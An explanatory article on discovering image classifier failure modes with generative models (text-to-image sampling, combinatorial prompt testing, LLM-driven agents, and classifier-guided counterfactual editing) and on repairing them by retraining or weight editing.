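# Finding and repairing image classifier failures with generative models, compared with editing the model's weights

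## What a failure mode is and what it means to repair one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Much of the research in this field uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with a thousand kinds of animal and object. A classifier can do well on average and still repeatedly get one kind of picture wrong. Researchers have developed two ways to deal with this. One uses image generators to find such failures, then trains the classifier on more generated pictures of that kind. The other changes a small, chosen part of the classifier's internal numbers (its weights) to correct one stated fault.

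Those internal numbers are called weights, and a modern classifier is a neural network with millions of them. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) describes the usual layout. A large first part, the backbone, turns the image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features. A small last part, the head, multiplies the features by a table of weights W and adds a constant b for each class. The result, Wf(x) + b, is one score per class. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a photograph of a fly, the output might be 70% fly, 25% bee and 5% spread over the other classes, so the classifier predicts "fly".

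Engineers train the network on labelled photographs. For each photograph, a loss function measures how bad the output was. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats.

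Training reduces the loss over the whole collection, so a kind of picture that supplies one training image in a thousand has little effect on the result. The procedure also doesn't check which part of the picture the network relies on. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays turned out to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The networks then often made mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapsed lung can be fatal.

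### Why the average hides it

A slice is a set of images that share stated attributes, such as "red hair" or "no chest drain". *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. In this example, the classifier is right 85% of the time overall but 60% of the time on people with red hair, who make up 3% of the data.

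Suppose the classifier gets 850 of 1,000 test images right. Thirty of the images show people with red hair, and it gets 12 of those wrong. If a repair fixes all 12 errors in this slice and changes nothing else, the error rate for people with red hair falls from 40% to zero, but overall accuracy rises only from 85% to 86.2%. That 1.2-point gain is about the size of the sampling error for accuracy measured on 1,000 images.

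Average accuracy can also hide the damage a repair does. If a repair corrects the 12 red-haired images but makes the classifier get 12 others wrong, the average stays at exactly 85%. To tell whether a repair worked, one has to measure accuracy on the slice and on the remaining images separately.

### The definition

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, state the idea formally. Let f be the classifier, y a class and z a description in words. Then z is a failure mode for y when

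P( f(x) ≠ y | x shows y and fits z ) > P( f(x) ≠ y | x shows y ).

A description is a failure mode for class y if the error rate on images of y that fit the description exceeds the error rate on images of y in general. In the running example, a classifier is much more likely to label a photograph of a fly as "bee" if the fly is sitting on a flower than it is for photographs of flies in general, so "on a flower" is a failure mode for the class "fly".

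Taken literally, the inequality is too loose, because a description that raises the error rate only slightly would qualify, so in practice researchers add a margin. Eyuboglu and colleagues require an accuracy gap of ten points, and *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) requires a gap of twenty. Xu and colleagues also require the slice to be rare, for instance under 5% of the training data.

They also differ on what to compare the slice with. Wiles and colleagues compare it with images of the same class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, also stays within the class, comparing images that have an attribute with images that lack it. Xu and colleagues compare the slice with the accuracy over all classes, as in the red-hair example. The choice matters when a whole class is hard. Suppose a classifier is right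 on 85% of all images but only 60% of flies. Compared with the accuracy over all classes, flies on walls, windows and cake will all look like failure modes, even if the background has no effect on accuracy.

Small slices can also look like failures by chance. HiBug2 keeps any slice with at least ten images, and it flagged 1,086 slices for a single standard network on a task with five kinds of bear. A classifier whose true accuracy is 85% on every slice will still score below 65% on about one in twenty slices of ten images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *GH-ESD* that a high error rate in a subgroup need not mean a systematic failure. They test whether errors become more frequent the more strongly an image fits the subgroup's description, a pattern less likely to arise by chance.

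The definition excludes adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image's pixels, too small for a person to see, that an attacker computes to make a classifier confidently wrong. The original and altered images look the same, so no description in words separates the one that fails from the one that doesn't. They also differ from a picture of a fly on a flower, which is an ordinary photograph that anyone might take. Adversarial perturbations are a separate problem with their own literature.

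### Two kinds of repair, and three things to ask of one

Finding a failure mode produces a description or a set of images, but repairing it requires changing the classifier. Xu and colleagues consider repair the harder task, and they criticize existing tools for repairing failures crudely after pinpointing them well.

The obvious way to repair a failure mode is to collect or generate more images of the failing kind, then either retrain the network from scratch on the enlarged training set or fine-tune it, which means training the finished network further by gradient descent on new examples. Xu and colleagues point out that simple fine-tuning on the failing images can make the network worse on images it used to get right. Ropinski and Kranz make a similar complaint and also cite the cost of collecting the data. Model editing is an alternative that makes a small, targeted change to the weights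 to alter the network's behaviour on specified inputs. It overlaps with fine-tuning because some editing methods also use gradient descent, but they apply it to a few selected weights and often use a single image.

*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists three properties that an edit should have, which apply equally to repairs with data. *Reliability* means that the repaired classifier is right on the example used for the repair. *Generalisation* means that it is also right on other images affected by the same fault. *Locality* means that its predictions on unrelated images stay the same, including those that were wrong. Researchers measure each property as a percentage on test images.

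A repair can be reliable without generalising or being local. For example, a photo app files a picture of a green teapot under "watering can". The user corrects it, and the app adjusts its network until that picture appears under "teapot", so the repair is reliable. But it doesn't generalise, because the same teapot photographed from the other side is still filed under "watering can". It also isn't local, because three pictures of actual watering cans have moved to "teapot".

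A repair can also have perfect locality and no generalisation. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) describes a patch that practitioners use, a lookup table that overrules the network on known problem images. The table leaves predictions on all other images unchanged, so it fails if the camera moves and produces a new image of the same scene.

Their experiments suggest that making an edit succeed is easier than leaving the network's other predictions intact. They took a network with a 6.3% error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and made 1,000 separate edits to it. In each edit, they gave one test image a randomly chosen label and ran gradient descent until the network predicted that label. Gradient descent on all the weights succeeded 98.8% of the time, usually within three or four steps, but it shifted the error rate on the test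 set by 3.8 points on average. With 10,000 test images, that is a change of about 380 errors per edit. Confining the same procedure to the earliest block of layers raised the shift to 18.3 points, while a different update rule confined to a later block reduced it to 1.77. The choice of weights evidently matters a great deal, though most of the random labels were wrong, and correcting real mistakes may well disturb the network less.

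Generalisation and locality also depend on which images one treats as having the same fault. Yang and colleagues count two images as neighbours if they are semantically similar, say from the same category or subpopulation, a definition that researchers could apply differently. If a fix for flies on yellow flowers also changes the predictions for flies on leaves, one researcher may record generalisation and another a side effect.

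### Looking for failures in the data one has

The easiest place to look for failure modes is an existing set of labelled images. However, the labels give only the class and not the other attributes of the image, so a picture labelled "fly" has no record of the flower that also appears in it.

Domino gets around this in three steps. It first uses a model trained on both images and text to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers and can be matched with phrases. It then looks for clusters of images on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake, and finally picks a phrase that describes each cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, built from photographs, X-rays and brain-wave recordings, in which they already knew the slice where the classifier did badly. Domino found that slice in 36% of the cases, 12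 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Chen, Li and Xu's *HiBug* chooses readable descriptions before it looks for failures. It uses a language model to list attributes that might matter for the task, such as hair colour, age or make-up. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then tags every image with these attributes, and HiBug groups the images by tag and flags the groups with low accuracy. HiBug also sorts failures by cause. Some occur because a kind of picture is rare in the training data. Others occur because the classifier relies on a feature that only tends to accompany the class, as when a lipstick classifier answers "no lipstick" because the person is a man. On 457 test problems of this second kind, HiBug named the feature responsible, or a synonym for it, 72.6% of the time.

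*CB-SLICE*, a slice discovery method from 2026, looks for combinations of concepts behind an error. In a standard test case, land birds photographed over water, its results indicated that the water alone did not account for the mistakes.

None of these methods can measure accuracy on a slice that is missing from the labelled set, as flies on flowers might be. If such flies make up one image in 10,000, collecting the ten that HiBug2 asks for takes 100,000 labelled images. Networks have often learned least about the rarest kinds of picture, so the methods are weakest where failures are most likely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in HiBug2 and try to guess at slices beyond their data, partly by swapping one attribute of a known bad slice for a similar one and partly by asking a language model. The bear classifier's accuracy on the slices the language model proposed was 18.4% lower than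 its overall accuracy, so some failures outside the data can be guessed.

With a generative model, one can test the classifier more directly by generating an image of a fly on a flower and checking how the classifier labels it. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) uses text-to-image models to test such rare combinations. Researchers disagree about whether the generated images are valid examples of their class and what share of real failures they cover.

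### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the generators in question are diffusion models, which learn to make images by learning to clean them up. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out the theory. During training, a program takes a real image x and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε.

As t grows, noise replaces more of the image, until only noise is left. A network receives the noisy image and predicts the noise in it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this many times, with rough shapes appearing before fine detail.

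A second network, called a text encoder, turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. The image network uses these numbers at each step through a mechanism called cross-attention. Many current models work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), a paper on add-on modules for image generators, summarises this arrangement.

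Guidance controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. In the version that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the trainers blank out the prompt for some of the training images, typically one in ten. The same network can then make two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = without prompt + ω × (with prompt − without prompt).

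At ω = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Above 1, it goes past that prediction in the direction the prompt shifts it, and the pictures usually match the words better but vary less. In a toy example with three classes, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance squeezes the samples of each class into a smaller region, further from the other classes. In a search for a classifier's mistakes, stronger guidance therefore makes the pictures more likely to show flies, but presumably less likely to show the unusual flies that the classifier mistakes for bees.

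## The case for broad search: sampling from a text-to-image model until the classifier errs

The most direct way to find failures with a generator is to produce many images of a class and keep those the classifier gets wrong. Nobody has to suspect in advance that, say, flowers cause errors. A generator trained on captioned web images can also produce combinations that a test set may lack, such as a crayfish in a net. Wiles and colleagues built such a search in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They combined two existing models, Imagen, which generates images from text, and Flamingo, which describes images in words. Their method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works even when the classifier's weights are secret.

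### From a class name to a description of the fault

A program first builds a prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", from the class name and a broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Imagen generates many pictures from this prompt, and the share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate for flies. Wiles and colleagues count only gross errors, in which the classifier's three highest-scoring classes include neither "fly" nor any class directly beside it in WordNet.

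The program sorts the failures by the wrong answer the classifier gave, then groups pictures that look alike. Flamingo describes each picture in a few short sentences, following the format of three captions the researchers wrote. Every description must start with the original prompt, so the word "fly" always stays in. To caption a group, the program starts with the sentence that Flamingo rates as most probable across all the group's pictures, then keeps adding the next best sentence. One such caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background.

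The caption is only a guess about what went wrong. To test it, Imagen generates new images from the caption and the classifier labels them. If the failure rate is well above the baseline, the caption describes a failure mode. The program then shortens the caption by testing each sentence separately with the original prompt and dropping adjectives from the best one, so that "it is on a yellow flower" becomes "it is on a flower". A user can also reword the caption to test another explanation.

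### What the search found

The main test used a ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and three classes picked at random. The table gives the rate of all failures, the rate of one particular wrong answer, and the number of images Imagen generated to measure it.

| Class and wrong answer | Added to the prompt | All failures | This wrong answer | Pictures drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, called a bee | nothing | 0.48% | 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
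| | "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish, called a chainlink fence | nothing | 0.93% | 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| | "it is in a net" | 6.31% | 1.73% | 1,200 |
| Persian cat, called a snow leopard | nothing | 0.11% | 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| | "the background is green" | 0.64% | 0.0032% | 625,000 |

Putting the fly on a flower makes the network about 500 times as likely to call it a bee. The factor is about 3,700 for crayfish in nets mistaken for chainlink fences, and 14 for Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards.

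These factors are so large partly because the baselines are tiny. The network still mislabels only seven in 1,000 flies on flowers as bees, and the overall failure rate for flies rises by 3.6 points, well short of the ten-point gap that Eyuboglu and colleagues require of a failure mode. The ratio is good evidence that the network relies on the flower, but much weaker evidence of how often a user would run into the problem.

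The three cases also involved some human choice, because Wiles and colleagues picked the wrong labels by hand. They chose to look for flies misclassified as bees, and the search then found the flower. They ran a fully automatic version on other classes and report 36 more pairs from it. The classifier labeled robins in flight as hummingbirds 7.35% of the time, up from a baseline of 0.0032%, and jeeps parked in snow as snowplows 17.86% of the time, up from 0.30%. In the weakest case, it labeled bees flying against a black background as rock crabs 0.18% of the time, about twice the baseline.

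### What a rare error costs

For each rate in the table, Wiles and colleagues had Imagen generate pictures until the classifier had given the relevant wrong answer on 20 of them. If the classifier gives that answer on a single picture with probability p, this takes about 20/p pictures. That is about 1.4 million for plain flies called bees (20 / 0.000014) and about 2,800 for flies on flowers (20 / 0.0072), which matches the numbers they report. Measuring all six rates took more than 15 million pictures.

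Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of the error rate, with a standard error of about 22%. The factor of 500 for flies could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 270 to 920, though it is certainly far above one.

Most of the computation goes into tracking one rare confusion. Failures of any kind are much easier to collect. At a failure rate of 0.48%, finding 20 takes only about 4,200 plain images of flies. But few or none of those 20 will be flies mistaken for bees, so a search this small could easily miss the flower's role.

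The search takes more images when the classifier is better. Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly test on ViT-B/8, a vision transformer that does much better on ImageNet. It misclassified plain flies as bees 0.0002% of the time and flies on flowers 0.0027% of the time. At those rates, finding 20 errors takes ten million images of plain flies, or 740,000 of flies on flowers. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, needed about 14 seconds on one V100 graphics chip for each usable picture from Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. At that speed, generating 1.4 million flies would take one chip more than seven months. Wiles and colleagues mention that steering the generator with gradients could produce errors faster, but they chose not to steer it.

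### Why each caption gets new pictures

Suppose that 15 of the 20 flies misclassified as bees are sitting on flowers. The flowers may not be the cause, because most of the flies that Imagen draws may sit on flowers, including the ones the classifier gets right. The 20 pictures also share other features, such as a blurred background, and some of these will be common by chance in such a small set. The set contains only failures, so its 100% failure rate doesn't help identify the cause.

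The new pictures were not selected for failing, so if the flower made no difference, the classifier would label them as bees at the baseline rate, with an expected 0.04 such labels in 2,800 pictures. There were 20. Testing on new pictures also helps catch mistakes in the earlier steps, because a caption that misdescribes its group usually won't raise the failure rate. As Wiles and colleagues point out, bad grouping can make the search miss a failure, but it doesn't invalidate the failures the search finds.

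Some selection bias remains, because a program that tries many captions and keeps the one with the highest failure rate will tend to keep one whose rate was high partly by chance. That caption therefore needs to be tested on another new sample. Wiles and colleagues in effect did this when they repeated the fly and crayfish tests ten times to check statistical significance. The error rates averaged 0.58% for flies on flowers and 2.09% for crayfish in nets, with no such errors on the plain prompts. They counted errors a little differently in these runs, but the results are close to the original 0.72% and 1.73%.

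### Other generators, real photographs and other classifiers

These results could still be specific to Imagen, so Wiles and colleagues tried the fly and crayfish captions with two other text-to-image models. With DALL·E 2, they made 30 pictures per prompt. Adding the flower to the prompt raised the number of flies classified as bees from zero to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish classified as chainlink fences from zero to four. With Stable Diffusion, they counted errors of all kinds, which rose from one to two for flies and from four to 16 for crayfish.

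Another test used 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. The number of bees rose from none to two, and the number of chainlink fences from none to four. These counts are too small to settle much. If flowers had no effect, both bees would still turn up among the flower photographs about one time in four. The corresponding chance for the four fences is about one in 18.

A larger check gave mixed results. Wiles and colleagues downloaded 100 photographs for each prompt from the 36 automatic pairs and ran five ResNet-50s on them. The share of robins classified as hummingbirds rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the search specified flying robins, and the share of jeeps classified as snowplows rose from 5.8% to 21.9% when it specified snow. Four other pairs showed smaller rises. For the remaining 30, the networks never made the predicted error, with or without the added description. Wiles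 and colleagues attributed this to having too few photographs. That could explain the absence of failures that occur once in 100 pictures or less, but not of more frequent ones. In the generated pictures, the network classified white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs 42% of the time, and 100 photographs should have been enough to show that. Perhaps the search engine returned photographs that didn't fit the description, or perhaps the failure is much rarer outside Imagen's pictures.

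To see whether other classifiers fail on the same pictures, Wiles and colleagues built two sets of failures. They used Imagen to generate up to 1,000 pictures from each of the captions of 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that classifiers get wrong. They kept a limited number of the failures: 12,332 pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified and 9,536 that a vision transformer misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of the first set, and a second transformer failed on 77% of the second. Three stronger networks, pretrained on a larger collection, failed on 39% to 53% of the first set and 50% to 61% of the second, compared with 5% to 9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

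The faults evidently aren't accidents of a single training run. But these sets contain only the pictures that already failed, and no newly generated ones. If Imagen left the mushroom out of a picture that was supposed to show one, every classifier would get it "wrong", and the picture would count as a failure that transfers.

### Searching a list of conditions

Sampling from a plain prompt mostly finds failures in the kinds of picture the generator produces often. For Persian cats, the search selected a green background. Wiles and colleagues then tried their own guess, a cat walking in the snow, and it produced more failures than the search result. The network misclassified the cat as a snow leopard five times as often as with the green background, and the overall failure rate was 8.15%, against 0.64% for green.

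*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* measures how uneven plain sampling can be. Metzen and colleagues divided cars into 100 subgroups by colour, background and type, then generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car." If the images had been spread evenly, each subgroup would have made up 1% of them, but the rarest made up less than 0.01%. When the prompt named the colour, background and type, every subgroup made up at least 0.5%.

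The PromptAttack method starts from a written list of the conditions in which a classifier has to work. For minivans, the list had four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, including "unspecified" where that was an option. A template turns each combination into a prompt. Generating 16 pictures for each of the 18,720 combinations would produce about 300,000 pictures.

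PromptAttack reduces the number with combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering that covers every small group of options without trying every full combination. Suppose that a fly can be on a flower or a wall, near or far, and in bright or dim light. That makes eight combinations, but four prompts are enough to include every pair of options:

- flower, near, bright
- flower, far, dim
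- wall, near, dim
- wall, far, bright

The third prompt will reveal an error caused by dim light on a wall, but none of the four will reveal one that requires a wall, dim light and distance together. The share of combinations that can be skipped grows quickly as the lists get longer. For the minivans, Metzen and colleagues covered every group of three options with 1,230 prompts, less than 7% of all possible combinations. That is close to the minimum, because the three longest lists alone contain 13 × 15 × 6 = 1,170 such groups, each of which needs its own prompt.

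One of the worst prompts described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer classified 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. Changing only one of these attributes at a time didn't cause the error, so a search that worked that way would have missed it. Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photographs that fit the description, and their five networks classified between six and eight of them as snowplows. Even the network that did best on the generated pictures, classifying about 1% as snowplows, misclassified six of the 16 photographs.

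Combinatorial testing fixes its prompts in advance, so it can't use early results to choose later prompts. Le Coz and colleagues compared it with methods that can. They measured the accuracy of a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a dog, using 50 pictures for each of the 1,032 sensible combinations of weather, place, time of day, colour and viewpoint. This took about 200 hours on one chip. They could then simulate different search strategies using the measured accuracies. Combinatorial testing found the worst combinations hardly faster than picking at random. Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the accuracy of untested combinations from those already tested and tries the most promising next, found all of the worst 10% after testing about 40% of the combinations.

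That comparison is somewhat unfair to combinatorial testing, which aims to try every small group of options. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss a combination that is difficult for reasons specific to that combination. Their chosen predictor adds up a separate effect for each attribute, so it would probably have trouble with a case like the orange minivan, where the attributes cause errors in combination.

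Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, borrows another shortcut from the statistics of experiments. With five attributes that each have two settings, eight well-chosen pictures can replace the 32 needed to cover every combination. An analysis of variance then estimates how much each attribute affects the classifier's loss. However, eight pictures aren't enough to separate the effect of one attribute from the joint effect of certain pairs. In Sarkar's main test, the analysis identified both faults planted in a classifier of simple shapes, but it used 5,000 pictures.

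### Language models that propose the fault

Structured search requires somebody to write the list, which is the problem open-ended search was meant to solve. Recent methods give that job to a language model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built around Claude Sonnet 3.5. Given a classifier and a class, SAIA suggests attributes that might raise the classifier's score, generates or edits pictures to test them, and records a conclusion. A second copy of the language model then writes prompts for two new sets of pictures, one with the attribute and one without. If the scores don't differ enough, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. In one run, SAIA first concluded that a network recognised teddy bears by their educational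 settings, then found that the highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear.

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 networks with known biases, such as a bird detector that gives full scores only when the bird is on a beach. SAIA described these biases more accurately than earlier methods, including a similar agent that never checked its conclusions. When the bias was strong, a language model judge chose SAIA's descriptions only about 60% of the time. Five other networks needed two attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. In another five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The agent without the check never found both.

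SAIA reported that, among networks in actual use, CLIP, which matches pictures with text, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This reliance causes a failure only if, for example, it lowers the score for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk enough that the detector misses the person. Li and colleagues warn that the language model's biases may limit what it tests. SAIA did worse at finding dependencies that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds only to men.

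Other researchers use language models this way without generating any pictures. Zhang and colleagues have a language model propose faults in object detectors and test them on real photographs, which raised precision on a benchmark of expert-defined faults from 0.63 to 0.73. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), an agent learns by trial and error to ask questions that vision-language models get wrong. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. Both methods avoid faulty generated pictures, though Zhang and colleagues' method still depends on the photographs available.

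*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) describes the largest recent search with generated pictures. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, takes a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and suggests ten changes: another object in the scene, a different look for the dragonfly, or a new setting. A filter removes captions that read unnaturally, the image generator SDXL draws the rest, and an object detector discards pictures where it finds no dragonfly. The search keeps the change that gives a ResNet-50 classifier the highest loss, then adds another, for up to three rounds. One resulting picture shows a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup by a blurred pond, with tiny planets orbiting it.

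For ImageNet, this produced 178,170 pictures. The average accuracy of four classifiers was 77% after one change, 49.5% after two and 24% after three. Accuracy on unchanged generated pictures stayed within a point of its level on real photographs, so the changes must have caused the drop. Eight stronger classifiers also did badly on pictures that the search had tuned only against the ResNet-50. All three rounds of the search take 1.68 minutes of chip time per picture, far less than waiting for a rare error to turn up would take.

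It is less clear how much of the drop consists of mistakes. People checked 699 of the pictures, and about 16% of those that the detector had passed didn't show the object. The search builds on the hardest picture in each round, and a picture without the object is very hard to label correctly, so the search may favour changes that crowd the object out. Adding a hot-air balloon was the most reliable way to lower accuracy. It was the hardest change for 569 pictures according to all six networks that Sivakumar and colleagues used to guide searches, and it lowered three other classifiers' accuracy by 11.9 points. But "balloon" is an ImageNet class, so a classifier that gives that answer has correctly named something in the picture.

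## The case for guided search: changing an image until the prediction flips

A generator given a plain prompt has no information about the classifier, which is why it took 1.4 million pictures to collect 20 flies mistaken for bees. Guided search uses the classifier to steer the generator. In training, gradients are used to adjust the classifier's weights. If the weights are held fixed, the same calculation can show how to change a picture to raise the score for another class. Starting from one photograph of a fly, a program can repeat this step until the classifier labels the picture a bee.

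The search produces a before-and-after pair of pictures, and the difference between them shows what the classifier relied on. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives an example where adding a beard to a picture of a blond person changes a classifier's prediction to "not blond".

Applying the gradient directly to the pixels usually produces an adversarial perturbation rather than a visible change. Researchers therefore change the numbers that go into an image generator, hoping the image it produces will still look like a photograph.

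### Small changes to an image's code

*Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) uses a variational autoencoder, a generator made of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. Similar codes usually give similar pictures, so a small change to the code of a handwritten 6 might make the digit thinner. Ten numbers per picture were enough for handwritten digits.

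Defuse takes a training picture with label y, computes its code μ, adds a little random noise ε, and decodes the result. It keeps the new picture x′ if the classifier f gives it a label other than y:

x′ = decoder(μ + ε), kept if f(x′) ≠ y.

Because the noise is small, x′ probably still shows class y, so a different prediction is probably a mistake. This search doesn't use gradients. Its only guidance is that it starts from a picture with a known label and stays close to it.

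A pile of single mistakes is hard to act on, so Defuse looks for areas of the code space where mistakes are concentrated. Slack and colleagues define a misclassification region as the set of pictures whose codes lie within a fixed distance of some central code, provided that

(pictures in the set that f gets wrong) / (all pictures in the set) > ρ.

They set ρ to 0.5. A clustering program groups the codes of the failures and determines the number of groups, up to 100. It stores each group as a centre and a spread, so it can draw new codes from the group and decode them into more examples. Five people then label each of ten examples per group, and the group counts as a region if the classifier's predictions differ from their labels on more than half. A person can give the whole region one label, which takes much less work than labelling every picture.

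Defuse found 19 failure regions for a classifier of handwritten digits, six for house numbers and eight for German traffic signs. In one region a classifier read thin sixes as ones, and in another the traffic-sign classifier read 50 km/h signs as 80 km/h. The three classifiers scored between 93% and 99% on ordinary test pictures but only about 28% to 31% on pictures from the regions. The low scores follow largely from how the regions are defined, since a group of pictures qualifies only if the classifier gets most of it wrong. People also found these pictures harder to label. For house numbers, an average of 67% of the labellers agreed on the majority label inside the regions, compared with 83% in the other groups, so some of the "failures" may be ambiguous digits.

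### Changes along named attributes

Defuse produces groups of failures, but a person still has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the user first lists attributes by name, such as "bangs" or "pale skin". The paper's system, ZOOM, then adjusts those attributes using a StyleGAN, a generator that draws a face or an animal's head from a list of style numbers s.

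To find out which style numbers to change, ZOOM uses the text half of CLIP. It subtracts CLIP's numbers for "a face" from its numbers for "a face with eyeglasses", then converts the difference into a direction d in the style numbers. With N attributes, the edited picture is

x̂ = G(s + w₁d₁ + … + w_N d_N),

where G is the generator and each w sets how much of an attribute to add or remove. Gradient descent adjusts only these w's, to minimise

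L(w) = α L_target + β L_struct + γ L_attr.

The first term is small when the classifier's prediction flips, the second when the image keeps its overall structure, and the third when CLIP's estimate of the attribute under test stays the same. Without the third term, the easiest way to make an eyeglasses detector answer "no eyeglasses" would be to remove the glasses. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between the terms.

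ZOOM also searches along one attribute at a time to compute a sensitivity score:

h_i = average of |f(x) − f(x̂_i)|,

where x̂_i is the picture after the search has changed attribute i alone. Suppose that changing the bangs lowers the probability of "young" from 0.9 to 0.3 for one face and from 0.8 to 0.6 for another. The score for bangs over these two faces is 0.4.

Luo and colleagues checked the scores on classifiers with planted faults. They trained one age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs, 10,000 older people without bangs, and only 100 people in each of the other two combinations. ZOOM gave bangs the highest score. For an ordinary classifier of cats and dogs, it scored green eyes and vertical pupils highest. This is less clearly a fault, since vertical pupils are a good way to recognise a cat.

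ZOOM flipped an age classifier's answer on 62% of faces when it could adjust five attributes, and on 93% with eight attributes and more steps. In the fly experiment, fewer than 1% of plain pictures were failures of any kind, so guided search needs far fewer pictures per flip. But the 93% is the share of faces for which some combination of edits changes the answer, however rare that combination may be in real photographs, so it isn't an ordinary failure rate.

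### Steering a diffusion model

A StyleGAN covers only the narrow subject it was built for. Diffusion models cover far more, and because they make a picture in many steps, the classifier can influence the result at many points. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which adds enough noise to a photograph to erase its details, then removes the noise while the classifier pushes the picture towards another class.

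Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a version for ImageNet classifiers, known as DVCE. At each step t, the program first estimates the finished picture x̂₀, because the classifier learned from clean pictures and can't read noisy ones reliably. The diffusion model on its own would draw the next picture at random around an average μ_t, with variance Σ_t. The program moves this average to

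μ_t + Σ_t ∇[ C_c log p(y | x̂₀) − C_d d(x, x̂₀) ].

Here p(y | x̂₀) is the classifier's probability for the target class y, d is the total difference in pixel values from the original photograph x, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the expression in brackets increases fastest. The first term moves the picture towards the target class, and the second moves it back towards the original. Augustin and colleagues scale the two gradients to the same length before weighting them, so one setting of C_c and C_d works for every picture.

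Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, search over the whole process at once. They run Stable Diffusion without randomness after the start, so the starting noise and the numbers for the prompt fully determine the picture x′. The program draws a picture, traces the gradient back through every denoising step, adjusts the noise and the prompt numbers, and tries again. To turn a photograph x into class y, it maximises

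log p(y | x′) − d(x′, x),

where d counts only changes outside the main object. People preferred the results to those of DVCE in 59.5% of cases and preferred DVCE in 18.1%.

For finding failures, their other objective is more useful. It takes two classifiers, f and g, and maximises

p_f(y | x′) − p_g(y | x′).

The search then produces a picture that f confidently assigns to class y but g does not, so at least one of the two classifiers must be wrong about y. Augustin and colleagues compared CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet and found that CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". The search found these errors without anyone having listed them in advance. Similar photographs from the web produced the same mistakes, so they aren't limited to generated pictures.

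### Faster and more faithful edits

DVCE goes through many denoising steps for each picture, and recent methods are much faster. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the edit to regions that matter to the decision, and its reported speed is more than 30 times that of its baseline. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the picture at one noise level, predicts the clean version in a single step, and stops as soon as the target class reaches a set probability. It edited 1,000 small pictures of faces in 6.37 minutes, about 0.4 seconds each, which is roughly three times as fast as MaskDiME.

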